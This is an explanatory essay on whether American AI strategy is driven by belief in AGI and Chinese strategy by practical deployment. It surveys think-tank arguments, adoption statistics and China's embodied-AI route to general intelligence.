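# Ideology or Pragmatism: How Scholars Describe American and Chinese AI Strategy

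## What the dispute is about

The United States leads the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and China is its closest rival. Scholars disagree about what each country is trying to achieve. On the usual account, American companies and officials are racing to build artificial general intelligence, a machine as intelligent as a person, because they believe that whoever builds it first will win nearly everything that follows. Chinese officials, on the same account, want AI that is useful now in factories, hospitals and government offices.

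VandeHei (2026) wrote in *Inside China's mind on AI*, published by the news site Axios in September, that America is obsessed with building better AI faster, and China with adoption and state control. A year earlier, Froman, who heads the think tank Council on Foreign Relations, asked in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* whether Americans were pursuing the wrong goal. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that benefits many industries at once, rather than artificial general intelligence.

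The contrast between ideology and pragmatism combines a claim about the two countries' goals with a claim about their motives, about whether each acts on faith or calculation. A writer can accept the first claim without the second. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says that both countries want economic growth, but that Americans expect it soon from the most advanced systems, while the Chinese expect it from narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer products. Faith plays little part in this account. VandeHei calls both countries obsessed and reports that the Chinese leadership worries most about AI turning against the regime, neither of which is businesslike.

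### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most writers share that core definition but add to it. Froman includes self-improvement, so a system that could do every office job but could not make itself better would fall short. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), an essay by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke, requires most cognitive tasks and adds the strategic advantages that are supposed to go to whoever builds AGI first. The definition used by Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, makes pursuing AGI look a lot like pursuing a market. He sets the threshold at more than 80% of human capabilities and reasons that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make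 up half of world output.

The Chinese term is also ambiguous. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean AGI or the more ordinary "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks instead of one. Specialists translate it differently. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's latest five-year plan, Paul Triolo reports that the plan calls for exploring artificial general intelligence, while Johanna Costigan translates the term as "general-purpose AI" and contrasts it with American definitions, which stress human-like intelligence.

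Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, a step beyond AGI. It is different from "Super Intelligence", which has been the US government's official name for all AI since 29 September 2026. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order introducing the name borrows its definition from an existing statute. The statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, which would include a program that suggests films. So when an American agency announces a programme in "Super Intelligence", readers can't conclude from the name alone that anyone there expects superintelligence.

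Recursive self-improvement is a cycle in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research. Much of the talk of a race depends on it. Froman asks what could happen in the months between if both countries reach AGI perhaps six months apart, and whether it would make the winner far stronger. If AI cannot speed up its own development, perhaps not much would happen, and the slower country would catch up. If it can, the leader's systems might improve faster than the follower's, and the gap would widen. A short lead could then become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could gain lasting dominance over all rivals. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin says the belief in such a permanent advantage is at the root of Washington's AI strategy, and considers that strategy's picture of the world incomplete.

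The frontier means both the most capable models at a given time and the work of building them. Deployment, which many writers call diffusion, means putting AI to use across an economy. The usual contrast associates America with the frontier and China with deployment, but Chinese companies appear to be interested in the frontier too. Chan puts the best Chinese models only "several months or more" behind the best American ones and mentions that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI.

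The slang term "AGI-pilled" appears throughout the literature. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, defined it in a footnote to a staged debate in 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". By its definition, an AGI-pilled person believes that AI able to surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains is possible, that it is likely "within years rather than decades", and that this justifies large-scale investment now. The newsletter applied the label to OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies.

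The definition combines three beliefs, and people hold them in different combinations. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke in The Wire China, most of China's influential policy advisers regard today's methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably not a sufficient one. These advisers accept that AGI is possible but doubt the timeline. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, expects superhuman AI built under present conditions to kill everyone and wants a worldwide halt to large training runs. He takes the technology seriously but is not AGI-pilled in ChinaTalk's sense, because he draws the opposite conclusion about investment. A government can also fund AGI research as a modest bet without being AGI-pilled.

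### Ideology and pragmatism

Writers in this dispute use "ideology" in two senses and switch between them. In one sense, an ideology is a belief system that people sincerely hold and act on. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published a reading of AGI belief as an ideology of this kind. It describes hopes and fears about AGI as a doctrine of the end times, with a final day and a force that holds it back.

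In the other sense, an ideology is a story that serves the interests of those who tell it. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* fits this sense, arguing that talk of a theoretical superintelligence draws attention, money and regulation away from harms that AI is already doing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that American AI companies invoke the danger of losing to China when they ask for new energy infrastructure, the scrapping of state regulation and access to copyrighted data.

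Different evidence bears on each sense. To show that an executive believes in AGI, it helps to find that the executive has given something up because of the belief, for example by turning down safer profits or accepting limits on a product out of fear of what comes next. To show that the executive is telling a useful story, it helps to look at what the company gains from the story and whether the story changes when the company's needs change. Both may well be true of the same person, who can sincerely expect AGI in two years and also find that saying so raises money. Neither sense settles whether the belief is true, because a convenient forecast can still be correct.

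Chinese practicality is open to the same suspicion. Froman describes a growing argument among Chinese technologists and officials that large language models (the technology behind chatbots) are not the best strategic path, and calls that argument self-serving. If American export rules keep the best chips out of China's reach, it is convenient to believe that systems needing those chips matter less. ChinaTalk's Believer goes further and dismisses one Chinese leader's cautious remarks about unrestrained competition as diplomatic talk meant to avoid alarming Americans.

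Pragmatism means choosing actions by their expected practical results, so what counts as pragmatic depends on what a person expects. A minister convinced that AGI will arrive in three years and double the economy would be pragmatic to invest heavily in it, just as a minister who thinks AGI is decades off would be pragmatic to invest heavily in factory robots. They disagree about a forecast, and calling one of them an ideologue does not help anyone judge whose forecast is better.

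A strategy can also look pragmatic when a lack of resources forced it. A laboratory that cannot get the hardware for large models may build small ones even if it would prefer large ones. Chan attributes the Chinese emphasis on efficient models partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital, and Froman leaves open whether China took its course "by choice or by necessity".

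### Whose strategy?

Phrases such as "China wants" and "American strategy" treat at least four kinds of actor as one: political leaders, ministries and agencies, firms, and researchers. These actors have different information and incentives, and a claim about one may not be true of another. At the end of its staged debate, ChinaTalk concluded that the question of whether China is racing to AGI "assumes a monolith where none exists".

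Political leaders set a country's direction, and it changes when they do. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, the Biden administration reportedly restricted chip exports partly to keep an AGI lead over China, whereas the Trump administration, as of September 2025, seemed more sceptical about AGI. That is a large shift within one government in under a year.

Ministries and agencies then turn a leader's phrase into budgets and rules, and may use the phrase differently. After the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, spoke of *tongyong rengong zhineng* in 2023, the industry ministry listed it as a funding area alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. American agencies also use their president's vocabulary inconsistently. Giella found a State Department page that opens with "Super Intelligence" and goes back to "AI" further down.

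Firms have to consider their customers and investors, and they disagree among themselves. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has said that the company's goal is AGI, while Robin Li, who runs the Chinese search company Baidu, has said that today's best systems are far from it. Both companies work under the same government and export controls, so neither factor can fully explain what a Chinese firm believes.

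Researchers' beliefs are the hardest to determine. *Mandate of AI*, an essay by visitors who interviewed Chinese AI researchers in person, reports that the researchers repeatedly gave one modest answer, that they wanted AI to replace them. The visitors took this for prudence, because the safest future to describe to foreigners who may write down every word is one that fits the state's vision. If the visitors are right, such interviews are weak evidence about private belief in either direction.

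The balance among the four also differs between the two countries. Costigan observes in DigiChina's forum that Americans discuss AGI largely in reaction to what the laboratories announce, whereas Chinese officials signal to companies what to emphasise. Charles Sun qualifies this in the same forum, saying that the Chinese state uses subsidies and purchasing to make going along with its aims the cheapest option for firms, rather than ordering them to build particular models. A Chinese founder's public statement may therefore be some evidence of what officials want, though how much is hard to tell.

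Analysts make mistakes when they treat evidence about one actor as evidence about another. A 2026 article in The Wire China says two strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, came as a surprise because analysts had taken Beijing's interest in deployment as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled", and so misjudged the laboratories. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the reverse mistake by citing Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty, as evidence of what the party-state thinks. His statement is some evidence of the party-state's view only if firms take their direction from the Party, and Sun's account supports only a looser version of that premise.

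Qian writes in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that one should settle what "AGI" means and who "China" refers to before asking how AGI-pilled China is. Qian's example is Shanghai's AGI Bar, which advertises itself as being all about bubbles.

### The documents that recur

Writers on every side return to the same few official acts.

- July 2017: China's State Council, the national cabinet, issues the New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
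- October 2022: the Biden administration restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them.
- July 2025: the Trump administration publishes America's AI Action Plan, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes as nearly a hundred federal actions.
- August 2025: the State Council sets out the AI+ initiative, a programme for using AI across industry, science and public services, after what Hope (2025), in *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*, counts as almost a decade of local trials.
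- March 2026: China issues its 15th Five-Year Plan, the central planning document for 2026 to 2030.
- September 2026: President Trump signs the order in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which renames AI "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch.

### Three positions

Analysts interpret these documents, and the conduct around them, in three main ways. Analysts who agree about China's strategy can still explain America's differently, as Chan and the two writers in The Wire China do.

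1. America is pursuing AGI out of a conviction that it is near and will be decisive, while China's leaders treat AI as a practical tool for the economy and the state; Froman, Chan and VandeHei all give versions of this view, with varying weight on the conviction.
2. China is pursuing AGI as well, with frontier research and deployment as two halves of one policy in the Jamestown Foundation's account, and with embodied AI (AI that acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine) as a route of its own in that of Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China’s Embodied AI*.
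3. The race to AGI is real only among American companies, which hold up a Chinese competitor to justify their own speed and to fend off regulation, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue.

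## First view: America pursues AGI, China pursues practical use

*China’s AI Strategy*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) in Washington, had drawn this contrast by May 2025. It counted AI safety as well as AGI among the American preoccupations. CSIS lists several later writers who agree, including Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired American general. Most of them want American policy to change. Schmidt and his co-author Selina Xu think AGI distracts American firms, and Shanahan and the legal writer Kevin Frazier want the United States to put more effort into applications, as China does. The view is often offered as advice to Americans, and writers who want Washington to take deployment more seriously have some reason to make China's deployment look impressive.

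### Chan's three reasons

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, has made the most careful case for this view. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) is puzzled that American and Chinese policymakers see similar stakes in quantum computing, fusion and space but differ on AI. Both think AI matters enormously, but only Washington talks about a race to AGI. This counts against explaining the difference by national temperament. If Chinese officials were simply more practical, we would expect them to be less enthusiastic than Americans about fusion too.

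The first reason Chan gives is doubt in China about the pace of AI progress and the technical route. Many American technology leaders believe in scaling laws, which they take to mean that adding computing power to today's kind of model will lead to AGI. Some give very short timelines. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said in February 2026 that most white-collar work would be automated within 12 to 18 months. Chinese technology leaders also talk about AGI, but Chan finds no such timelines among them. In what Chan calls a rare warning about jobs, a senior DeepSeek researcher put the danger 10 to 20 years away.

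A planner might have to divide a budget between a giant data centre for training models and software for hospitals. The data centre earns its full return only if the present method leads to AGI before the chips are out of date, while the hospital software earns something either way. The more the planner doubts the method or the timing, the stronger the case for the hospital software.

Chan's second reason is that Chinese discussions of AGI mostly lack the American assumption that the winner takes all. If the first country to reach AGI did win everything for good, even a 10% chance of getting there might justify an enormous investment, so a planner who doubts AGI also needs a reason to think that arriving late is survivable. At a summit on AGI at Tsinghua University, Yao Shunyu, whom the Chinese company Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, said that "once a technical path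 is validated, Chinese teams can rapidly replicate" it and sometimes do better, as with electric cars. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, pointed out that the internet began in America and that China caught up and then led in consumer applications. On this view, a planner can let the Americans pay to discover what works, copy it, and spend the savings on using it.

Chan's claim is about Beijing, but both speakers are researchers. Many officials may share their confidence, though a summit of AI scientists is indirect evidence of that.

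A country also can't copy a frontier model in a few months unless its laboratories are already near the frontier. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics likewise describes Chinese laboratories as fast followers, but concludes that they are more AGI-pilled than most people believe. The comparison with cars would fail if recursive self-improvement works, since a good electric car doesn't help its maker design the next one.

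The third reason is that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. Chan sees the AI+ initiative as a successor to "Internet+", a 2015 programme that similarly spread the internet through industry and public services. "Nobody 'won' the internet," Chan writes. What mattered was who made the most of it over the long run. Such a technology is of little use until its users have changed how they work, so a planner who thinks of AI this way will worry about whether hospitals have usable data and whether factories have staff who can run the systems. One of Chan's examples is an Alibaba tool that looks for pancreatic cancer.

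In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan described the Chinese effort as several races, for efficiency, for adoption and for bringing AI into the physical world. To get more from less hardware, Chinese laboratories favour "mixture-of-experts" models, in which only a fraction of the parameters are active for each piece of text, and they store a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. This work helps deployment, because models that need less hardware are easier to put in a phone or a clinic. But it is weak evidence of anyone's goal, since Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories do it "largely out of necessity".

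Robots are somewhat better evidence, since a chip shortage does not require a government to favour humanoids. The Chinese company Unitree announced that it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are trying them on their assembly lines. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan adds the example of smartphones that operate apps to order food or book concert tickets. Chan argues that officials see physical AI as suited to China's strengths in manufacturing and electronics. That is a practical motive, although someone could also develop robots as a route to AGI.

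The first of the three reasons is the most likely to be weakened by new developments. Chan wrote in February 2026 that official statements did not suggest AGI was close. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned of an "intelligence explosion" that could threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Some readers take the piece as the journal's own opinion, and it doesn't call for slowing down. Still, if officials are starting to expect fast progress, the case for deployment will depend more on their belief that China can catch up.

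### The staged debate

ChinaTalk staged a debate over whether China was racing to AGI and sided with the Skeptic, who doubted it, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, no national AGI project, and no effort to centralise resources. It also found an enormous funding gap between Chinese and American laboratories.

Some of the Skeptic's best evidence concerns speed. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and grant a licence before it could release the product to the public. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably not have made one of its leading companies wait. The Believer replied that caution is compatible with belief, and that Chinese thinkers who worry about extinction must take transformative AI seriously. That seems right, but it shows only that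 some people in China take AGI seriously, not that the government was hurrying towards it.

They also disagreed about why nobody in China had built a cluster of 100,000 chips. The Believer blamed American export controls. The Skeptic answered that China had added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but had scattered them among small and often underused sites. The Skeptic blamed a lack of belief in AGI. That inference is less certain than the Skeptic suggests. Chips owned by many firms and local governments may stay scattered because no owner wants to give them up, whatever the owners think about AGI.

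ChinaTalk judged only China's intentions, not its ability to build AGI, and warned that the arguments might soon be out of date. It said its assessment would change if the government or big investors radically centralised resources and the public tone also changed. Since one newsletter wrote both sides of the debate and judged the result, the debate is best read as a well-organised account of the evidence at the time. Its tests for whether a country is racing also lean towards an American or wartime model, so a country where several private companies pursued AGI with quiet official approval would fail most of them.

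### Sheehan's contrast

Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI* and reported that, by September 2026, people had become less certain that China wasn't AGI-pilled, partly because of leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace nevertheless told Thompson that the United States and China have different stories about AI.

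Sheehan says Xi Jinping sees AI as enabling a huge number of industries, hence "AI plus" manufacturing or "AI plus" science. In America, Sheehan says, AGI "has always been the anchor for how everybody sees AI". When a model solves a famous mathematics problem or a safety test goes wrong, Americans immediately ask whether AGI is close. According to Sheehan, China's political leaders don't view the same events with AGI in mind.

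In the heading for this passage, Thompson compares China to a polytheist, for whom AI is one important technology among several, and America to a monotheist. Sheehan's comments only partly fit the comparison, because Sheehan also says that AI is now "far and away the technology they care the most about" in Beijing. ChinaTalk concluded in 2025 that AI was one priority among many. If both were right at the time, AI has become a higher priority in Beijing while the official view of its purpose has changed little.

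The contrast is hard to test because it concerns how people interpret news. An American who already expects AGI may read too much into each breakthrough, and an official who thinks of AI as an industrial tool may see too little in it. Sheehan allows for this, saying that the safety community has long been drawn to its conclusion but isn't necessarily wrong. "AI plus manufacturing" is also a frame, and a leader who holds it could miss a development that doesn't fit, so Sheehan's account doesn't quite praise China for open-mindedness.

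### Ding's theory of diffusion

On whether concentrating on use would be a good way for China to become powerful, many who hold the first view rely, openly or not, on an argument by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is about why some countries gained more than others from past industrial revolutions.

Ding argues against the older "leading sectors" theory, which holds that a country rises by inventing the key technologies first and dominating a few new industries, whose profits carry it ahead of its rivals. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, recalls that the American policy establishment feared Japan on these grounds in the 1980s, when Japan led in consumer electronics and semiconductors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory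 to Hegemony* describes the leading sectors theory as a sprint and Ding's as a marathon.

Ding focuses instead on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, which can improve work in almost every industry. He argues that any one industry is too small a part of an economy to lift national growth for decades. A technology that spreads through all of them can do so, but only slowly, because each industry has to adapt it to its own tasks. The country that gains most is therefore the one whose institutions spread the technology widely, for instance by training large numbers of ordinary engineers, and decades of higher growth make that country more powerful. A different country may well have invented the technology. According to the Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a summary from Ding's own university, he supports the argument with historical cases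 and statistical analysis.

In his essay *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), Ding distinguishes innovation capacity, a country's ability to make new breakthroughs, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through the economy. The two usually go together, because a country has a head start in adopting its own inventions and much practical knowledge is hard to pick up from abroad. But a country can be strong in the first and weak in the second, and Ding's main example is the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. It launched the first satellite, came to lead the world in research spending as a share of national output, and produced about twice as many science doctorates as the United States. One comparison of countries across nine fields of technology ranked it first at pioneering innovations but last at putting them to use. By the 1970s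 its productivity growth was slowing, and Western assessments of its technological strength turned out to be much too high.

In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that China today resembles the Soviet Union of the 1960s more than a country that is good at deploying technology. He calls this problem a diffusion deficit. China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial software, smart sensors and robots. Ding also counted the universities able to train ordinary AI engineers, using the low bar of at least one researcher with at least one paper at a leading AI conference. For 2020 and 2021, he found 29 in China and 159 in the United States. He considers high-speed rail and mobile payments real successes, but exceptions.

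Holders of the first view often use Ding's theory to suggest that China has the wiser strategy, but Ding himself told The Wire China that the United States is better at spreading key technologies. The theory can support Chan's description of Chinese goals and still imply that China will struggle to meet them. Ding does share the worry about American policy, and argued in a ChinaTalk interview that the United States should avoid getting locked into any one technological path. His evidence on China has also aged. On Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, the host asked Ding whether China's enthusiasm for open-source software might finally be closing its deficit in spreading technology, and the two discussed how he might revise the chapter on China for a second edition.

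Ding (2023) told the US Senate that the theory concerns economic competition and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. It therefore offers little reassurance to a government that fears a rival's AI might disable its weapons. The historical cases also all involve technologies that people had to install. Engineers had to redesign factories to use electric motors, for example, so a shortage of engineers held the factories back. Someone who expects AGI would say that it could do much of the engineers' work itself, which would shrink the slow, human part of diffusion. The two sides disagree about whether AI will follow the same pattern as electricity, and the history of electricity isn't enough to settle the question.

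### Does China deploy more?

Ding's measures mostly cover older technologies. CSIS compared three surveys on AI and found that they contradict one another. The software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed organisations. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed respondents in Greater China and North America, regions that extend beyond China and the United States. Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 have used a generative AI product in a given period, and its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) extends those estimates into 2026.

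| Survey and period | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents using AI, by region | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, first half of 2025 | People aged 15 to 64 using generative AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | The same | 16.3% | 28.3% |
| Microsoft, first quarter of 2026 | The same | 16.4% | 31.3% |

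In the SAS survey, Chinese organisations were much more likely to use the technology, but American organisations were slightly more likely to have fully implemented it. These results don't conflict, because a company may count as a user even if only one department is running a trial.

The McKinsey result is closer to a tie than CSIS suggests. CSIS reports that 25% of respondents in Greater China regularly use AI for work and 31% use it for both work and private purposes. The figures for North America are 15% and 42%. Each region's two figures add up exactly to its total, so the first must cover people who use AI only for work. Total work use is then 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. CSIS also describes these totals as shares of respondents in one passage and shares of organisations in another, which is a reason not to rely on them.

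Microsoft's data are evidence against the idea that China is ahead in AI adoption. The American lead grew from 10.9 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 14.9 in early 2026. China's rise of 0.1 points in the latest period was the smallest of any economy in the table and left it below the world average of 17.8%. In the second quarter of 2026 the American figure reached 33.0%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news summary that gives no figure for China. Even so, the United States ranked only 21st in both quarters, far behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.

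China has more users than the United States despite its lower rate of use, because its population is larger. CSIS calculated that the early 2025 rates meant about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States. Applying the early 2026 rates to the same populations gives roughly 160 million and 69 million. These totals matter to a company seeking customers, but the share of people using AI matters more for Ding's theory, in which growth depends on how much of the economy has changed its methods.

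The Chinese figure is uncertain. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that the estimates rest mainly on computers running Windows and on Microsoft products such as Bing and Copilot, and that consolidated data for China was lacking. Microsoft adjusts for differences in devices and internet access, but this can't fully replace missing observations, so the near-standstill in China may partly reflect a lack of data. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the measure covers selected websites and apps and omits AI inside other software, including the systems that businesses run. It therefore leaves out uses such as reading hospital scans and inspecting factory parts, which the AI+ initiative is meant to promote.

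China's clearest lead is in industrial robots. CSIS counts 2,027,200 working in Chinese factories in 2024 and 393,700 in American ones. This seems to conflict with Ding's remark that Chinese firms have been slow to adopt robots, but the raw count doesn't adjust for China's larger manufacturing sector, and many factory robots involve little AI. American firms are ahead in cloud computing, which makes it easier to roll out new software across a company, and CSIS thinks China's low use of the cloud slows its deployment of AI. Adoption surveys also don't credit the country that supplied the model. When Airbnb runs its customer service on a model from Alibaba, a survey records only American adoption.

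Weak adoption figures do not refute Chan's claim, because it concerns what Chinese policymakers are trying to do. A government may make deployment a national programme precisely because firms have been slow to deploy. The figures are stronger evidence against the idea that America is giving up practical use to pursue AGI. The American share of users rose by three percentage points between late 2025 and early 2026, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all from companies working at the frontier, were among the most prominent products available to them.

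## Second view: China is pursuing AGI as well, by its own route

Some writers accept that Beijing wants AI in factories and hospitals, but think China is also making a serious effort to reach AGI. A country can evidently pursue both aims at once, since American companies build the most advanced models and also reach a large share of the working-age population.

Scholars who hold this view disagree about who in China is pursuing AGI. In the strong form of the view, AGI is a goal of the Chinese state. In the moderate form, scientists and companies want AGI and are slowly winning over a government that is mostly interested in other things. The difference matters for forecasting because a state project could use public money and computing centres immediately, whereas scientists would have to compete for them with officials' other priorities.

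### The Jamestown argument

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued for a strong version of this view in October 2025. It describes AGI as a top priority for the Party's technology planners and says that breakthroughs in general models and deployment across the economy are the two "inseparable pillars" of Chinese policy. In its account, deployment brings growth and profits, which support the Party's claim to rule, while breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology and may lead to AGI. On this reading, a plan to put AI in factories is part of an AGI strategy, and analysts are wrong to treat it as a sign that Beijing doesn't care about AGI.

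Deployment could help research by producing data that improves models. *Two Loops* (2026), a report from the commission that advises the US Congress on China (USCC), describes this feedback and how the Chinese government encourages it by treating data as a factor of production. But any software company can improve its product by watching customers use it, even one with no interest in AGI.

Jamestown's best evidence is probably the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020, two years before ChatGPT made general AI fashionable. The city government helped set it up with backing from the science and education ministries, and with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer vision researcher who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles. BIGAI's task is to build "general intelligent agents"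 with the core cognitive abilities of a person, so "general" is unlikely to mean ordinary multipurpose software here.

Other local programmes followed. In 2023 the Beijing government promised shared computing power, open training data and ways of testing for AGI, and said it would explore embodied and brain-inspired systems as new paths to AGI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. Shanghai's programme of April 2025 divided AGI into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

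Some of Jamestown's other examples are weaker. It cites a contest in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 companies, and one in Anhui with more than 300 teams, where winners could get large subsidies for setting up locally. Jamestown translates both as competitions in "innovation application". They look like deployment programmes with a fashionable label, which is easy to apply because *tongyong rengong zhineng* is ambiguous.

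Jamestown's argument also relies on what the Party calls the "new national system", in which the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products. When the investment firm Shanda recruited Dai Jifeng, a Tsinghua professor, to start an AGI company, Jamestown saw this as private investment following Party priorities. But DeepSeek's recent success alone might have led an investor to do the same.

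The bigger problem is that almost any Chinese AI policy would fit the argument. Jamestown writes that a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping presupposed AGI ambitions, although Xi did not use the term, and it takes his 2025 remarks as tacit endorsement. If "frontier" always includes AGI, and deployment is the other half of AGI policy, the argument would also fit a government that wanted the best possible AI for its industries and had no opinion about AGI, since it would have issued much the same documents.

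The Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, describes something close to the two pillars, but without the top-priority project. *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (Lu, 2026) contrasts an American "model-centric path" with a Chinese "general-purpose infrastructure path". The American path concentrates resources on better models, which brings faster breakthroughs but risks locking the country into one technique. The Chinese path builds up computing networks, data and places to use AI, and keeps several techniques open, but it is difficult to coordinate and nobody can plan when breakthroughs will come.

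Lu and Jamestown both think China is on a path to AGI, but they disagree about whether Beijing has said so. Lu writes that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI", while Jamestown says AGI has become an explicit policy goal.

### Pressure from below

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab holds a moderate version of this view, writing in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The executive summary of the new five-year plan does not mention AGI. Qian thinks officials probably support robots because they are worried about low birth rates and a shrinking workforce, not because they hope for machines that improve themselves.

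The scientists who do hope for AGI describe their work in terms that officials already use. State-backed laboratories interpret the AI+ initiative creatively, so that research on AI agents or AI for science can count as carrying it out. Academics publish reports on how AGI would help manufacturers or help manage public data. A state institute with AGI in its name, which is part of Jamestown's evidence, may therefore show only that some scientists were good at getting funding.

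Qian thinks the scientists are gaining influence. The plan's list of promising fields (multimodal, agentic, embodied and swarm intelligence) resembles leading scientists' earlier descriptions of the path to AGI, and one of them briefed the Politburo in 2025. The resemblance suggests that scientists influenced the plan, but planners may also have influenced the scientists, because those who depend on state funding have good reason to anticipate what planners will write.

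### The embodied route

Qian finds a recurring theory in Chinese writing on AGI about how a machine could reach human-level intelligence. In an interview, Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), summarized the theory as building a brain, giving it hands and feet, letting it act on the world, and using the results to change the brain.

The brain starts as a multimodal model, which takes in images, sound or video as well as text. The reasoning is that language alone gives a system too little grasp of its surroundings. Yan Junjie, who runs China's MiniMax, says AGI is inherently multimodal. DeepSeek has also bet on multimodality, along with natural language, mathematics and coding.

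The brain also needs a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will change after an action. When a chatbot plans, it works through steps in language. A system with a world model could instead predict that a cup would fall if a gripper pushed it a certain way, and choose a different push. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-affiliated laboratory, describes this as a move from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world. It expected world models to become the main path to AGI in 2026.

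The robot then lets the AI act in the physical world. Simulations can produce a great deal of practice data, but the physical world is more complicated than any simulation, and people who favour this route expect its feedback to be more valuable. Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor who pioneered the study of embodied AI in China in the 1980s, describes three stages toward AGI. Language models first interact with people, then AI agents interact with virtual worlds, and finally robots interact with the physical world.

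When a robot drops a cup, that physical feedback becomes training data, and the updated model tries again. Eddie Wu of Alibaba argues that a model trained on a fixed stock of data can't get beyond what people have already expressed, whereas a system acting in the world can keep producing new data. Wu expects such a system to eventually improve its own training infrastructure and architecture, and to become more intelligent than its original training allowed.

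Chinese organisations are developing AI models for robots and collecting data to train them. Alibaba has released a model called RynnBrain, and Ant Group has published another, LingBot-VLA, which it describes as a step toward AGI. Local governments pay for training centres where hundreds of robots practise real tasks, some under remote human control, to generate the data.

Not everyone in Chinese AI shares this plan. Qian reports that DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots, that Z.ai puts coding agents at the centre of its work, and that ByteDance and Tencent have invested more in world models. Turing Award winner Andrew Yao considers embodied AI crucial but expects large models to remain the core. According to Qian, however, they all rarely treat coding as the one skill that will lead to the rest.

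Coding has that role in the leading American laboratories. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected recursive self-improvement to begin once AI was good enough at coding and research. Sam Altman of OpenAI set 2028 as the target for AI that can build its own successor without human help. On this theory, whoever starts the cycle first wins, and China's robots hardly matter. But if intelligence requires a body, American laboratories may be automating only part of the work of building AGI.

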